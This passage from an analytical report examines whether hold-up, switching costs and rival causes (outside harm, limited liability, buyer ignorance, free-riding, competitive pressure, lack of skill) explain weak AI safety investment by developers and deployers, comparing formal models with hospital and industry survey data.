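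Copying could still weaken safety work that involves both the developer and the customer. A developer that fears distillation has reason to show customers less of a model's written reasoning, because it is useful training data. A hospital could use the same reasoning to check why its assistant had sent a patient to the slow queue. None of the accounts of the xAI case shows that OpenAI withheld such information as a result, or that a customer's checks got worse.

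## What do formal models of AI supply chains predict?

Hold-up can occur only if the firms settle or reopen their terms after one of them has invested. If the terms are set before the investment and stay fixed, the investor may still underinvest, but for some other reason. Four recent models of AI supply arrange these steps differently. In each model, at least one firm can do too little safety work by some standard, but only one model is a clear case of hold-up.

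### The developer trains before it sells

Tsoy models one developer that serves several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much safety data to collect for training. Each deployer then bargains with the developer over a fee, decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally chooses how much to sell.

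The developer collects *n* examples and a deployer adds *k* more. Together they are worth *k* + *n*^ρ examples to that deployer, where ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's data fits the deployer's task less closely. Accidents add *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β to the deployer's cost per unit sold. This cost shrinks as the data grows, but each new example helps less than the last.

A deployer stops when the next example would cost more than it saves. This gives

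*k* = max(0, *K* − *n*^ρ), with *K* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the deployer's cost per example and *A* measures how much its profit falls when its unit cost rises. So every deployer has a target, *K*, and makes up whatever the developer has left undone.

The developer's choice depends on whether the deployers are still adding data. If they are, and the developer charges a flat fee, it chooses

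*n* = (*N*φρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)),

where *N* is the number of deployers, φ is the developer's share of the gain from each bargain, and λₚ is its own cost per example. The damage from accidents, *b*, does not appear in this formula. While the deployers are filling the gap, extra data from the developer prevents no accidents and only saves the deployers the cost of collecting their own. If the developer has already done enough for all of them, the formula becomes

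*n* = (*N*φρβ*bA*/λₚ)^(1/(1+ρβ)),

and the damage counts. The developer invests less in either case if it charges by the token, because a fee on use costs a deployer more than it brings the developer.

The developer may collect too little data because it pays the full cost but, because of φ, recovers only part of what the data is worth to the deployers. Suppose there are 40 deployers, each example costs 1 to collect, ρ is ½, and each deployer has a target of 100. If the developer gets half the gain from each bargain, it collects (40 × ½ × ½)² = 100 examples. These are worth 10 to each deployer, which adds 90 of its own. The industry would do better if the developer collected 400 examples, worth 20 to each deployer, and each deployer added 80. Every product would have the same protection, but the industry would collect 3,600 examples in total instead of 3,700.

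In this example, the developer's shortfall wastes money and leaves safety unchanged. It would lower safety only if the deployers were adding nothing. That result holds only if deployers can replace the developer's work with their own, which is doubtful for a hospital that can't see how a model was trained or change its weights.

Competition pushes the deployers the other way. Suppose five of them (*N* = 5) sell moderately similar products, with a similarity γ of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is 1. Tsoy's formulas then put each deployer's target 53% above the level that would maximise industry profit. Part of what a deployer gains from fewer accidents is business taken from its rivals, which adds nothing to the industry's total profit. The target is still 3% below the best level for market welfare, which also counts the customers' gain from cheaper products. Deployers exceed that level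 too if γ²(*N* − 1) + γ is greater than 2. With γ at 0.8, they would exceed it by 9%.

In an extension that also counts direct harm to customers, the best level of investment usually rises. It can fall if most accidents can't be prevented with more data, because safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them, and the extra sales lead to more of the remaining accidents.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The formulas describe errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become smoothly rarer as training data grows. They also assume that deployers lose money when something goes wrong. A catastrophe could do far more damage than any deployer could pay for, so we can learn little about catastrophic risk from the finding that competition encourages safety spending.

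In the basic model, only deployers bear the cost of accidents. Tsoy finds that moving some of their existing liability to the developer would change the fees but not safety investment, because the developer would pass its share on to the deployers. Rival developers and open-weight models also change only the fees. They give a deployer a better alternative, and therefore a larger share of the gain, but they don't change the value of one more safety example while the deployer stays with the developer.

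Switching costs therefore have no effect on the deployers' safety work here. Each deployer knows its fee before it collects any data, and nobody changes the fee later. The developer's position is closer to hold-up, because it spends money before it bargains. But its data serves all 40 deployers, and none of them reopens an agreement. Its problem is mostly that, like many sellers, it can't charge customers the full value of a better product. The deployers would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately, so they never do.

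### A revenue share fixed in advance

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and a deployer who start with a fixed division of the revenue. The developer brings the AI to some level of safety, and the deployer then raises it further. Neither can change the division afterwards, so neither can hold the other up.

In the simplest version, the developer's cost is the square of the safety level it reaches, the deployer's cost is the square of the increase it adds, and revenue equals the final safety level. If the firms split revenue equally, each receives 0.5 per unit of safety it adds, so it stops when its marginal cost reaches 0.5. The developer raises safety to 0.25 and the deployer adds another 0.25, for a final level of 0.5. A single owner of both firms would raise it to 1.

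The shortfall comes from free-riding, which means leaving someone else to provide a benefit that you will share. It costs the two firms a quarter of their possible profit. The loss was the same in the earlier hold-up example when the work was fully specific and the split was equal, because in both cases the investor keeps half of what its effort is worth. But free-riding needs a different remedy, because a promise not to reopen the terms would not help here.

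Laufer and colleagues then add a regulator that announces minimum safety levels before anyone invests. The table shows the results for a fixed equal split.

| Rule | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the deployer only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the deployer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

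The middle row is surprising because the final level falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, when the rule sets a minimum below what the firms were already achieving. Without a rule, a developer that cuts its work by 0.1 lowers the final level by 0.1 and loses revenue. With a minimum of 0.49, the developer can do nothing and save all its costs, because the deployer would still make a tiny profit by doing all the work needed to reach the minimum. Laufer and colleagues find the same fall when the firms bargain over the split after hearing the rule.

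With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and near the bottom of that range safety falls by a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more in revenue than it saved in costs, so it would not change its behavior. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, but the developer still leaves most of the work to the deployer.

In the later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let firms invest in performance as well as safety. They find that, with quadratic costs, weak rules backfire whenever the market already rewards some investment in both. This can happen when the rules cover both firms, if they fall mainly on the deployer, but not when they cover only the developer.

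Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and their omission of competition and fee bargaining. Judging by the formulas, a more specific reason may be that Tsoy's deployers already make up for whatever the developer leaves out, so a minimum below their own target gives the developer no new opportunity to do less. In the simple version of Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated deployer adds 0.25 to whatever the developer provides, and makes up a shortfall only when the rule requires it. Whether a weak rule for hospitals would backfire therefore depends on whether hospitals would have compensated for a less careful developer without the rule.

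Requiring a minimum safety contribution from each firm can help both, because each is willing to do more if the other will too. Suppose they informally agreed to raise safety to 1, with each contributing 0.5. Once the developer had contributed its half, the deployer would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding 0.5. A developer that expects this does not contribute its half. The two minimums make the agreement binding, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

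A contract could make the firms' promises binding, as regulation does, if an arbitrator could measure safety as well as the regulator can. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple revenue share is not the best contract for these firms. Their case for using regulation this way is therefore strongest where a regulator can test an AI system in ways that a contract can't provide for.

### Lock-in, monitoring and mitigation

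Switching costs matter more in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026). The developer first chooses how easy its system will be to audit and how much it will do to reduce harm (mitigation). The deployer sees both choices, then decides whether to adopt the system, and then how much to monitor it. If harm occurs and there is enough evidence, the developer pays a penalty and the deployer recovers some of its losses.

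A deployer gains from monitoring only if it can act on the evidence. Burnat and Davidson assume that switching costs weaken its recourse, because a threat to leave is less believable when leaving is expensive. A deployer that would recover a share δ of its losses without switching costs recovers only δ/(1 + *s*) when the switching cost is *s*. A locked-in deployer therefore monitors less and produces less evidence. The developer then expects fewer penalties and does less to prevent harm.

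The developer also makes its system only as auditable as customers require, because more openness would help others penalise it. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", in which the paperwork meets the standard but mitigation stays below the social optimum.

In their worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 with no mitigation. Monitoring *m* and mitigation *e* must satisfy two equations:

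*m* = (0.6 − *e*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*)/(1 + *s*)

*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*)/(1 + *m*) + Δ, up to a maximum of 0.6

Here Δ is the extra pressure from independent audits that neither firm controls. The social optimum is to remove the harm completely.

| Setting | Switching cost *s* | Independent audit Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
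| Portability | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

An audit strength of about 0.42 would remove all the harm at any level of switching cost, so both reforms aren't necessary, although the last row might suggest they are. Portability alone wouldn't be enough, because solving the equations with no switching cost still gives expected harm of about 0.21, compared with about 0.42 under extreme lock-in. Even in a model built around lock-in, at least half of the worst-case harm has other causes.

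Monitoring falls to zero in the last row because there is nothing left to find. So a hospital might monitor less because it is neglectful or because the developer has made the system safer.

Two assumptions limit how far the example applies to the triage assistant. The first is that monitoring only produces evidence and never stops a harmful answer from reaching anyone. But a nurse who checks the assistant's decisions protects patients even if the hospital can't get compensation, so lock-in gives the hospital less reason to cut that work. A hospital that can't leave might even check more carefully, because it has no other way to protect itself. The second assumption is that audits are independent and lead to penalties. Burnat and Davidson accept that auditors may be captured by the firms they inspect or exist mainly for show, in which case they would contribute little.

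In Burnat and Davidson's model, no one changes a price or any other term. The developer also chooses its mitigation first, and the deployer sees it before adopting, which rules out hold-up through quality. In that kind of hold-up, a developer would neglect its safety work once the hospital had become dependent, and so take part of the quasi-rent without raising its fee. Mitigation is low in the model because recourse is weak and evidence is scarce.

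### A platform that can reset its terms

Only Xie models the full sequence of a hold-up. The platform first decides how much of their work deployers can take with them if they leave. After the deployers have built their agents, the platform sets its fees, and each deployer then stays or leaves.

In the basic version, the platform takes as much as it can without driving the firm away. A firm that has put in effort *e* is left with what that effort would earn elsewhere, *r*(*p*) × *e*, where *p* is the degree of portability and *r* rises with it. If the effort costs *ce*²/2, the next unit brings the firm *r*(*p*) and costs it *ce*. It therefore stops at

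*e* = *r*(*p*)/*c*,

which is the protected return on each unit divided by the cost parameter. Value that the firm can't take elsewhere has no influence on its effort.

That effort is worth more to the platform and its firms as a whole. It has a direct value, *F*(*e*), and it also makes other firms' agents more useful. A payment agent, for example, can allow a purchasing agent to complete an order that it could previously only recommend. With *N* firms, Xie writes this second value as *G*(*Ne*). At the effort a firm chooses, the value of another unit exceeds what the firm would get from it by

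[*F*′(*e*) − *r*(*p*)] + *G*′(*Ne*).

The part in brackets is the hold-up, because it is direct value that the platform can take. The last term is a spillover to other firms, and it would remain even if the platform let each firm keep all the direct value of its work.

In Xie's illustrative example, hold-up accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the effort each firm chooses and the level that would be best for the platform and its firms together. Spillovers account for the rest. With six firms and no added portability, the protected return is 0.8 and *c* is 4, so each firm's effort is 0.20. Effort would rise to 0.31 if the platform could take none of the direct value, but the best level is 0.65. Hold-up's share depends heavily on the spillover Xie chose, and with no spillover it would explain the whole gap. A hospital's triage tests probably do little for other companies' products,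 so hold-up might matter more there than in Xie's example.

The platform also loses from low effort, because it has less to charge for. Xie calculates that, when records of the firms' work are fairly reliable, a platform seeking only its own profit would set portability at 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Effort would then be 0.41, about twice its level with no added portability. A developer that depends on its deployers for revenue has a similar reason to protect them, though the model doesn't guarantee it will protect them enough.

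### Portability or a promise on fees

A platform can raise the protected return in two ways. It can promise to limit its future fees, or it can make the firm's work easier to use elsewhere. If the promise adds *x* to the protected return and a rival platform accepts a share *q* of the transferred work, Xie's formula becomes

*e* = (*r*₀ + *x* + μ*pq*)/*c*,

where *r*₀ is the return that was already safe and μ is the strength of the protection from portability. The firm doesn't care which method protects its return. In Xie's example, removing the hold-up completely would require raising the protected return from 0.80 to 1.25. A fee promise worth 0.45 would do it. So would a portability of 0.225, since μ is 2, if the rival accepted everything. If the rival accepted only half, portability would have to be 0.45. If it accepted a fifth, even full portability would not be enough.

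A promise restricts the platform when circumstances change, while portability leaves it free to raise prices or remove an unsafe agent. But portability can expose private data, help competitors, and carry over outdated records that mislead people in a new setting. Total cost is lowest when an extra unit of protection would cost the same from either method. The best mix shifts towards portability when costs are unpredictable and safety changes are frequent, and towards the promise when data is sensitive and records are unreliable.

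For the triage assistant, the portable work would be the hospital's test cases, logs and review records. Because this evidence can go out of date when a model changes, Xie recommends that a transferable record state the task, the version, the test procedure, who issued it and when. More reliable records make transfers safer, but they don't always lead a platform to allow more transfers. They also make it easier for firms to leave, so the platform has to let firms keep more of their return.

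Xie's comparison assumes that the rival platform announces in advance how much transferred work it will accept and sticks to that amount, while the first platform can't commit to future fees. If the rival could change the amount after the firms had invested, they would face another hold-up and invest less. A hospital might be in that position if a rival developer offered free migration and then raised its prices.

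### What a price guarantee would change

Real contracts combine these sequences. A hospital that signs a one-year price before it starts work is in the position of Tsoy's deployers for that year, and of Xie's deployers at renewal, when the developer can change the price. If the hospital's filters last three years and yield equal returns each year, two thirds of the return comes after that first renewal.

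The models also differ on what would happen if a developer guaranteed its prices for longer. In Xie's model, deployers would do more safety work. In the models by Tsoy and by Laufer and colleagues, deployers already know their terms, so a guarantee would add nothing. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a guarantee would help the deployer only if it also improved the deployer's recourse when something went wrong.

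Nobody has calibrated any of the four models to data. Burnat and Davidson call their example "illustrative rather than calibrated", and Xie's numbers do not describe any particular platform. Laufer and colleagues set their costs and revenue to 1 for convenience, and Tsoy gives formulas without estimating their parameters. Xie also ran an experiment, using five small language models in place of firms. Neither a fee promise nor portability led them to invest more, although the correct answer was to invest 1.33 units more on average. Xie treats this as a test of whether the language models could work out the best choice, and fewer than a quarter of their answers were optimal. Readers can use the four formal models to work out the direction of an incentive under stated assumptions, but not to estimate the size of any shortfall in practice.

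| Model | Who invests | When the terms come | Who falls short | Benchmark | Is the cause hold-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | Developer, then deployers | After the developer invests, before the deployers do | Possibly the developer, while deployers often exceed the industry benchmark | Industry profit or market welfare | Only partly, because the developer's work serves every deployer |
| Laufer and colleagues | Developer, then deployer | Before either invests | Both | The two firms' joint profit | No, it is free-riding |
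| Burnat and Davidson | Developer mitigates, then deployer monitors | No bargaining, with penalties and recourse given from the start | Developer | Social optimum | No, it is weak recourse and scarce evidence |
| Xie | Deployers | After they invest | Deployers | Combined value to the platform and its deployers | Yes, together with spillovers |

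## Is safety work too low, and what else could explain it?

The claim about hold-up concerns the effort firms put into safety, but much of the evidence that people cite for weak safety work concerns low disclosure or reports of harm. These are at best indirect evidence for the claim, because a firm that publishes no test results may still test thoroughly, and a careful firm can have accidents.

### What deployers report doing

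The best figures on effort come from American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, from the US health department's technology office (ASTP/ONC), covers 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024. Predictive AI here means models that estimate things like a patient's risk of returning to hospital, not chatbots.

| Check by the hospital | Did it for at least some models, 2024 | Did it for most or all, 2023 | Did it for most or all, 2024 |
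|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that among hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 47% did all three checks for most or all of their models, while 33% did none of them for most of their models. The hospitals reported their own conduct, and only about half of those invited took part in the survey.

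These figures show that effort is uneven and was rising, but not that it is too low, because a hospital might reasonably skip a bias test on a model that predicts how many beds it will need.

Less is known about the tools most similar to the triage assistant. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that by 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 32% offered patients a chatbot. It covers who uses and supplies these tools, but not how hospitals test them. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident they could produce a complete record of an AI system's actions within 30 days.

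Outside healthcare, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built AI agents and surveyed the builders of 86 working systems. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials of one version against another. But of the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% had people check the agents' work. Most systems also took no more than ten steps before a person stepped in. These teams did little formal testing but a lot of supervision, which is also safety work.

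Business surveys give lower figures. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, 48% of 351 respondents said their organisation monitored AI systems in use. But only 30% had put generative AI into regular use, so some organisations without monitoring may have had little to monitor. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), more than half of respondents did not know how quickly they could stop an AI system in a security incident, though a colleague might have known.

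McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, contains the closest thing to an admission by firms that they underinvest. For almost every type of risk, more respondents considered the risk relevant than were doing anything about it. This suggests that firms do too little by their own standards, although a firm can sensibly leave a relevant risk alone if reducing it would cost too much.

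### What developers disclose, and what goes wrong

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for public information on 30 widely used agents. They found nothing for 135 of 240 safety entries, and 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. This is evidence of low disclosure. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and they acknowledge that companies may do safety work they don't publish.

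The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and three failed. The grades combine what companies do with what they disclose, and they don't measure spending. They also mostly cover safety work that serves all of a developer's customers, whereas hold-up threatens work done for one customer.

Estimates of how much developers invest in safety are rough. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a newspaper column, estimates staff numbers and compares spending on safety roles to "a rounding error". *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses a language model to sort the titles of the labs' publications by topic, so it measures publications rather than spending.

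Counts of harm are an even less direct measure of safety effort. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Hospitals' use of generative AI more than doubled over about the same period, and if use elsewhere grew as fast, recorded incidents per use fell. In McKinsey's survey, the share of organisations reporting an incident stayed at about 8%.

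### Signs of hold-up in this evidence

If hold-up weakens safety work, firms that own both the model and the product should do more of it. Hospitals fit this pattern. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that, in a *Health Affairs* study by Paige Nong and colleagues, 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Local testing was more common at hospitals that had built their own tools than at those using their record-system vendor's algorithms, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

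But hospitals that build their own models also tend to have more money and more data scientists, and either could explain the extra testing. ASTP/ONC also found more testing among customers of the leading record-system vendor, which also supplies many of them with AI models. If dependence on a vendor strongly discouraged testing, one might expect these customers to test less, though they may also be larger and richer than other hospitals.

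The agent index shows a similar pattern. Only four agents had their own safety reports, separate from those on the underlying model. All four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which own their models but are also among the richest and most closely watched companies in the industry. Having more than one supplier was not associated with more openness. Business platforms were the agents most likely to let customers choose among several developers' models, yet they had the most gaps, with no information for 66% of their safety entries. This is only weak evidence against hold-up, because many of these platforms leave safeguards to their customers.

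Hold-up should also reduce fitted work more than portable work. Fine-tuning is about as closely fitted to a model as safety work gets, and 14 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used models without it. Teams avoided it because it took a lot of work and they would have to repeat it whenever the developer changed the model. These reasons suggest that teams were avoiding work that would become obsolete, rather than guarding against hold-up.

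The main obstacles that firms named in these surveys were speed, money and knowledge, not a supplier's power over price or access. But the surveys may not have offered dependence on a supplier as an answer, and a manager could blame "budget" without asking why a safety project looked like poor value.

### Harm to outsiders

A hospital and a developer may neglect safety work because other people would receive much of the benefit. Unlike hold-up, this externality should reduce portable work as well as fitted work, and it should do so even if one company owned both the model and the assistant.

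One feature in the agent index comes close to testing whether companies skimp on protecting outsiders. An agent can digitally sign its requests so that the websites it visits can verify where they came from. This mainly protects the websites, which are usually not the company's customers. Staufer and colleagues found signatures only in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic and Google also own their models, so no outside developer could hold them up, yet the index records no signatures for their agents. This pattern fits the skimping explanation, though it covers only one feature, and some agents have less use for signatures than others.

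The earlier worked example can show how hold-up and harm to outsiders combine. As before, *x* units of effort cost the hospital *x*²/2 and are worth 12*x* to the two firms together. Suppose each unit also reduces harm to outsiders by 6. Each unit is then worth 18 to society, so the best level of effort is 18. Without hold-up, the hospital would stop at 12, because it gains nothing from reducing that harm.

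If the hospital would lose a fifth of the value by leaving (*s* = 0.2) and the firms split the gain equally, it chooses 10.8 units, which is 7.2 below the social optimum. Hold-up accounts for 1.2 units of that shortfall, or one sixth. If the work is useless elsewhere (*s* = 1), the hospital chooses 6 units, which is 12 below the optimum, and hold-up accounts for half of the shortfall.

For any outside harm *h* per unit, hold-up's share of the shortfall is

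6*s*/(6*s* + *h*).

If each unit spared outsiders a harm of 60, hold-up would account for only 9% of the shortfall, even with *s* = 1. So a better contract between the two firms could fix a smaller share of the shortfall when the harm to outsiders is greater.

The next table compares two remedies. One removes the hold-up, for instance with a binding price. The other makes the hospital pay for the harm to outsiders. Social surplus is the value of the effort to everyone, minus its cost.

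| | Effort, *s* = 0.2 | Social surplus | Effort, *s* = 1 | Social surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 10.8 | 136.1 | 6 | 90 |
| Hold-up removed | 12 | 144 | 12 | 144 |
| Hospital pays for outside harm | 16.2 | 160.4 | 9 | 121.5 |
| Both remedies | 18 | 162 | 18 | 162 |

Making the hospital pay for outside harm does about three times as much good as removing the hold-up when there is little specificity, but removing the hold-up does more good when there is full specificity.

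A law that made hospitals fully liable for their assistants would also make price commitments from developers more valuable. Once the hospital has to pay for outside harm, its filters are worth 18 per unit to it instead of 12, so it has more to lose by leaving and the developer can demand more. With *s* = 0.2, hold-up then reduces effort by 1.8 units instead of 1.2.

### Limited liability

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up worth $10 million sells a triage assistant that could cause $100 million of damage. An extra check would cost $300,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of this damage from 2% to 1%. On average, the check would prevent $1 million of damage a year, but it would save the start-up only $100,000, because the start-up would go bankrupt after paying $10 million. So the start-up skips the check, whereas a company worth $1 billion would pay for it.

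Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, include this problem in a model of when firms release an AI product that may be unsafe. An unsafe product can cause a catastrophe, and the firm pays for only part of the damage. Perhaps surprisingly, they find that partial liability can give a lone firm the right incentive. A firm also receives only part of the benefit of its product, since users usually gain more than they pay. The incentives match when

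harm the firm doesn't pay for / harm it pays for = users' gain / firm's profit.

If users gain three times as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it paid for all the harm, it might hold back a product worth releasing.

If limited liability is the main cause, a firm's safety effort should depend on how much it has to lose. Compulsory insurance should raise effort, at least if insurers charge careful firms less, and firms should most neglect harms that are rare and very large. If hold-up is the main cause, effort should depend on how hard it would be for the firm to leave its developer, regardless of the firm's wealth.

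Small companies seem to monitor less. Gradient Flow's report puts the share of them that monitor at 9% in one place and 29% in another, both well below the overall 48%. But 40% of small firms named a lack of budget as an obstacle, so the difference may have little to do with bankruptcy. Limited liability also explains little about a large hospital group, which could pay for most of the harm its assistant might cause.

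### What buyers can't see

If hospitals can't tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, they won't pay extra for the testing, so developers have less reason to do it. Low disclosure is direct evidence for this explanation because it is part of the cause. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

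Firms in such a market would tend to favor safety work that customers can check. The agent index fits this prediction well. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, such as a certificate for data security, but 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, has several certificates and has undergone a security test, but HubSpot gives no details of the test's methods or results. A purchasing department can easily verify a certificate, but the certificate is weak evidence that the agent behaves well.

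A proposed US rule could help test whether the main problem is buyers' ignorance or hold-up. In December 2025, the health department proposed to stop requiring AI model cards in one of its certification standards for hospital software, according to *The VIBE-HI framework*. A model card is a short document describing how a model was built and tested. If the main problem is ignorance, removing the cards should lead vendors to test less. If it is hold-up, the change should have little effect on testing, because it would not alter anybody's price, notice period or cost of leaving.

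### Free-riding

A developer and a deployer can each leave safety work to the other, as in Laufer and colleagues' model. Staufer and colleagues found that the makers of tools for building agents often offer optional safeguards and leave customers to set them up. Hospitals may instead trust their record-system vendor to have tested its algorithms, which is another possible reason those hospitals test less.

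Free-riding can also happen within an organisation. In the ASTP/ONC survey, 74% of hospitals said more than one body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and each might assume another had done the evaluation. McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI scored an average of 2.6 on its four-level scale, against 1.8 for those without one. But organisations that take safety seriously are probably more likely both to appoint an owner and to score well.

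Rivals can also free-ride on each other. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm can wait for its competitor to release a similar product and learn from what goes wrong. Too few firms therefore release early, which is a different problem from too little testing. But a hospital could similarly let another hospital find the assistant's faults.

Free-riding differs from hold-up most clearly in which safety work it reduces. It mostly reduces work that others can use, such as a public set of triage test cases, because a hospital that pays for such work shares the benefit with everyone. Hold-up instead reduces work that is useful with only one developer. We would also expect a deployer that free-rides to do less when its developer does more. A contract that assigned each task to one firm might prevent this.

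### Competitive pressure

In Gradient Flow's survey, the most commonly cited obstacle to governing AI well was pressure to release products quickly, named by 45% of respondents and 56% of technical leaders. This is some of the most direct evidence for any of the rival explanations because it comes from people who do the work, although they may also find tight deadlines a convenient excuse.

Choi and colleagues show how a race can start even when both firms would earn more by waiting. Each of two firms can release its product now or test it first, and the first to release wins a larger share of the market. The lead is worth most if both products turn out to be safe, because the early firm then keeps customers that a safe rival would otherwise have won. Similar technology makes an early release more tempting because it makes the two products more likely to be safe or unsafe together.

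Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model a longer race to build AI that matches people at most mental work. In their model, as more firms join, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals in the model slow down too. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This finding doesn't show that they spend less on safety.

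These results seem to contradict Tsoy's finding that competition generally leads deployers to do more safety work, but the models assume different rewards. In Tsoy's model, deployers win customers by having fewer accidents and gain nothing by being first. Hospitals probably fit Tsoy's model better, since few patients choose a hospital because it had a chatbot before nearby hospitals did.

If competitive pressure is the cause, we would expect a firm to cut slow safety work just before a launch, especially when a rival has released something, whether or not the work is portable and whether or not the firm owns its model. Everson and colleagues found that hospitals with thorough checks on predictive AI were more likely to be planning to adopt generative AI within a year than to be using it already, which may be a sign that careful checking takes time.

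Making it easier to switch developers is harder to use as a test between the two explanations, because it would weaken the race as well as the hold-up. Choi and colleagues list switching costs among the advantages of being first, since early customers find it expensive to leave. If safety work improved after switching became easier, researchers would have to check which kind of work had improved. A weaker race should give developers more time to test their models before release, while less hold-up should lead deployers to do more fitted work.

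### Skill and plain cost

Many firms say they don't know how to do safety work. Nearly 60% of McKinsey's respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main obstacle to responsible AI, up from about 50% a year earlier. In Stanford HAI's report, 59% of respondents cited knowledge gaps and 48% cited budget limits. The knowledge figures are so close that both may come from the same survey, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

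Testing can also be expensive for reasons unrelated to any supplier. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed worked in regulated fields with no public data, and spent months collecting and labelling test cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that thorough testing of agents that take many steps is too expensive for most deployers. If so, a single owner of both firms would skip much of it too, and the level of testing would not be too low by the joint-profit standard, though it could still be too low for society.

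According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and her colleagues suggest several reasons why hospitals skip local tests: cost, a lack of technical capacity, underestimating the harm, having no financial incentive and believing that nobody requires the tests. Hold-up is only one of many possible causes of a weak financial incentive.

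If skill is the main constraint, free training or loaned engineers should increase both fitted and portable safety work, and a price guarantee should change neither. Common ownership would help only if the new owner brought expertise.

| Explanation | Work that suffers most | Would a price guarantee help? | Would one owner for both firms help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-up | Fitted to one developer | Yes | Yes |
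| Harm to outsiders | Work that protects outsiders, fitted or portable | No | No |
| Limited liability | Prevention of rare, very large harms | No | Only if the owner has more to lose |
| Buyers can't judge safety | Work that customers can't check | No | Partly, because customers of the joint firm still couldn't judge |
| Free-riding | Work whose benefits others share | No | Yes between developer and deployer, but not between rivals |
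| Competitive pressure | Slow work before a launch | No | No |
| Lack of skill | Technically difficult work | No | Only if the owner brings expertise |

Several of these explanations may be true at once, and all of them may apply to the same firm. It would therefore be useful to know how much safety work would increase if hold-up alone disappeared, and two studies could help to estimate this.

### Comparing work before and after a change in notice

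The earlier suggestion to compare two developers' customers could also use a change in notice periods, such as when Anthropic shortened its notice before retiring a model. Researchers would need records of safety work from before and after the change, such as time sheets or a product's code history, and would sort the work into fitted and portable items.

Suppose they found the following hours per month.

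| | Fitted work, before and after | Portable work, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of the developer that cut its notice | 100 → 80 | 100 → 95 |
| Customers of the other developer | 100 → 98 | 100 → 99 |

Fitted work fell by 15 hours more than portable work among the affected customers, and by 1 hour more among the others. The difference of 14 hours is the estimated effect of the shorter notice. A budget cut or a rush to launch that affected both kinds of work equally would not change this estimate, nor would a trend shared by both developers' customers.

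Obsolescence could also explain the 14 hours. To check this, researchers could compare customers that already had a tested second supplier with those that depended on one developer. Both groups' fitted work would lose its value just as quickly when the developer retired the model, but customers with a second supplier would have much less to fear from the developer's demands. Obsolescence is the likely cause if both groups cut their fitted work equally, while hold-up is more likely if only the dependent customers cut it. The comparison would be imperfect because firms that prepare a second supplier may be more careful in other ways.

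### Giving hospitals different kinds of protection

An experiment could avoid that problem. Many hospitals buy supplies through purchasing groups, and a large group could randomly assign members that use the same developer's model to four arrangements:

- a three-year price ceiling that also covers replacement models
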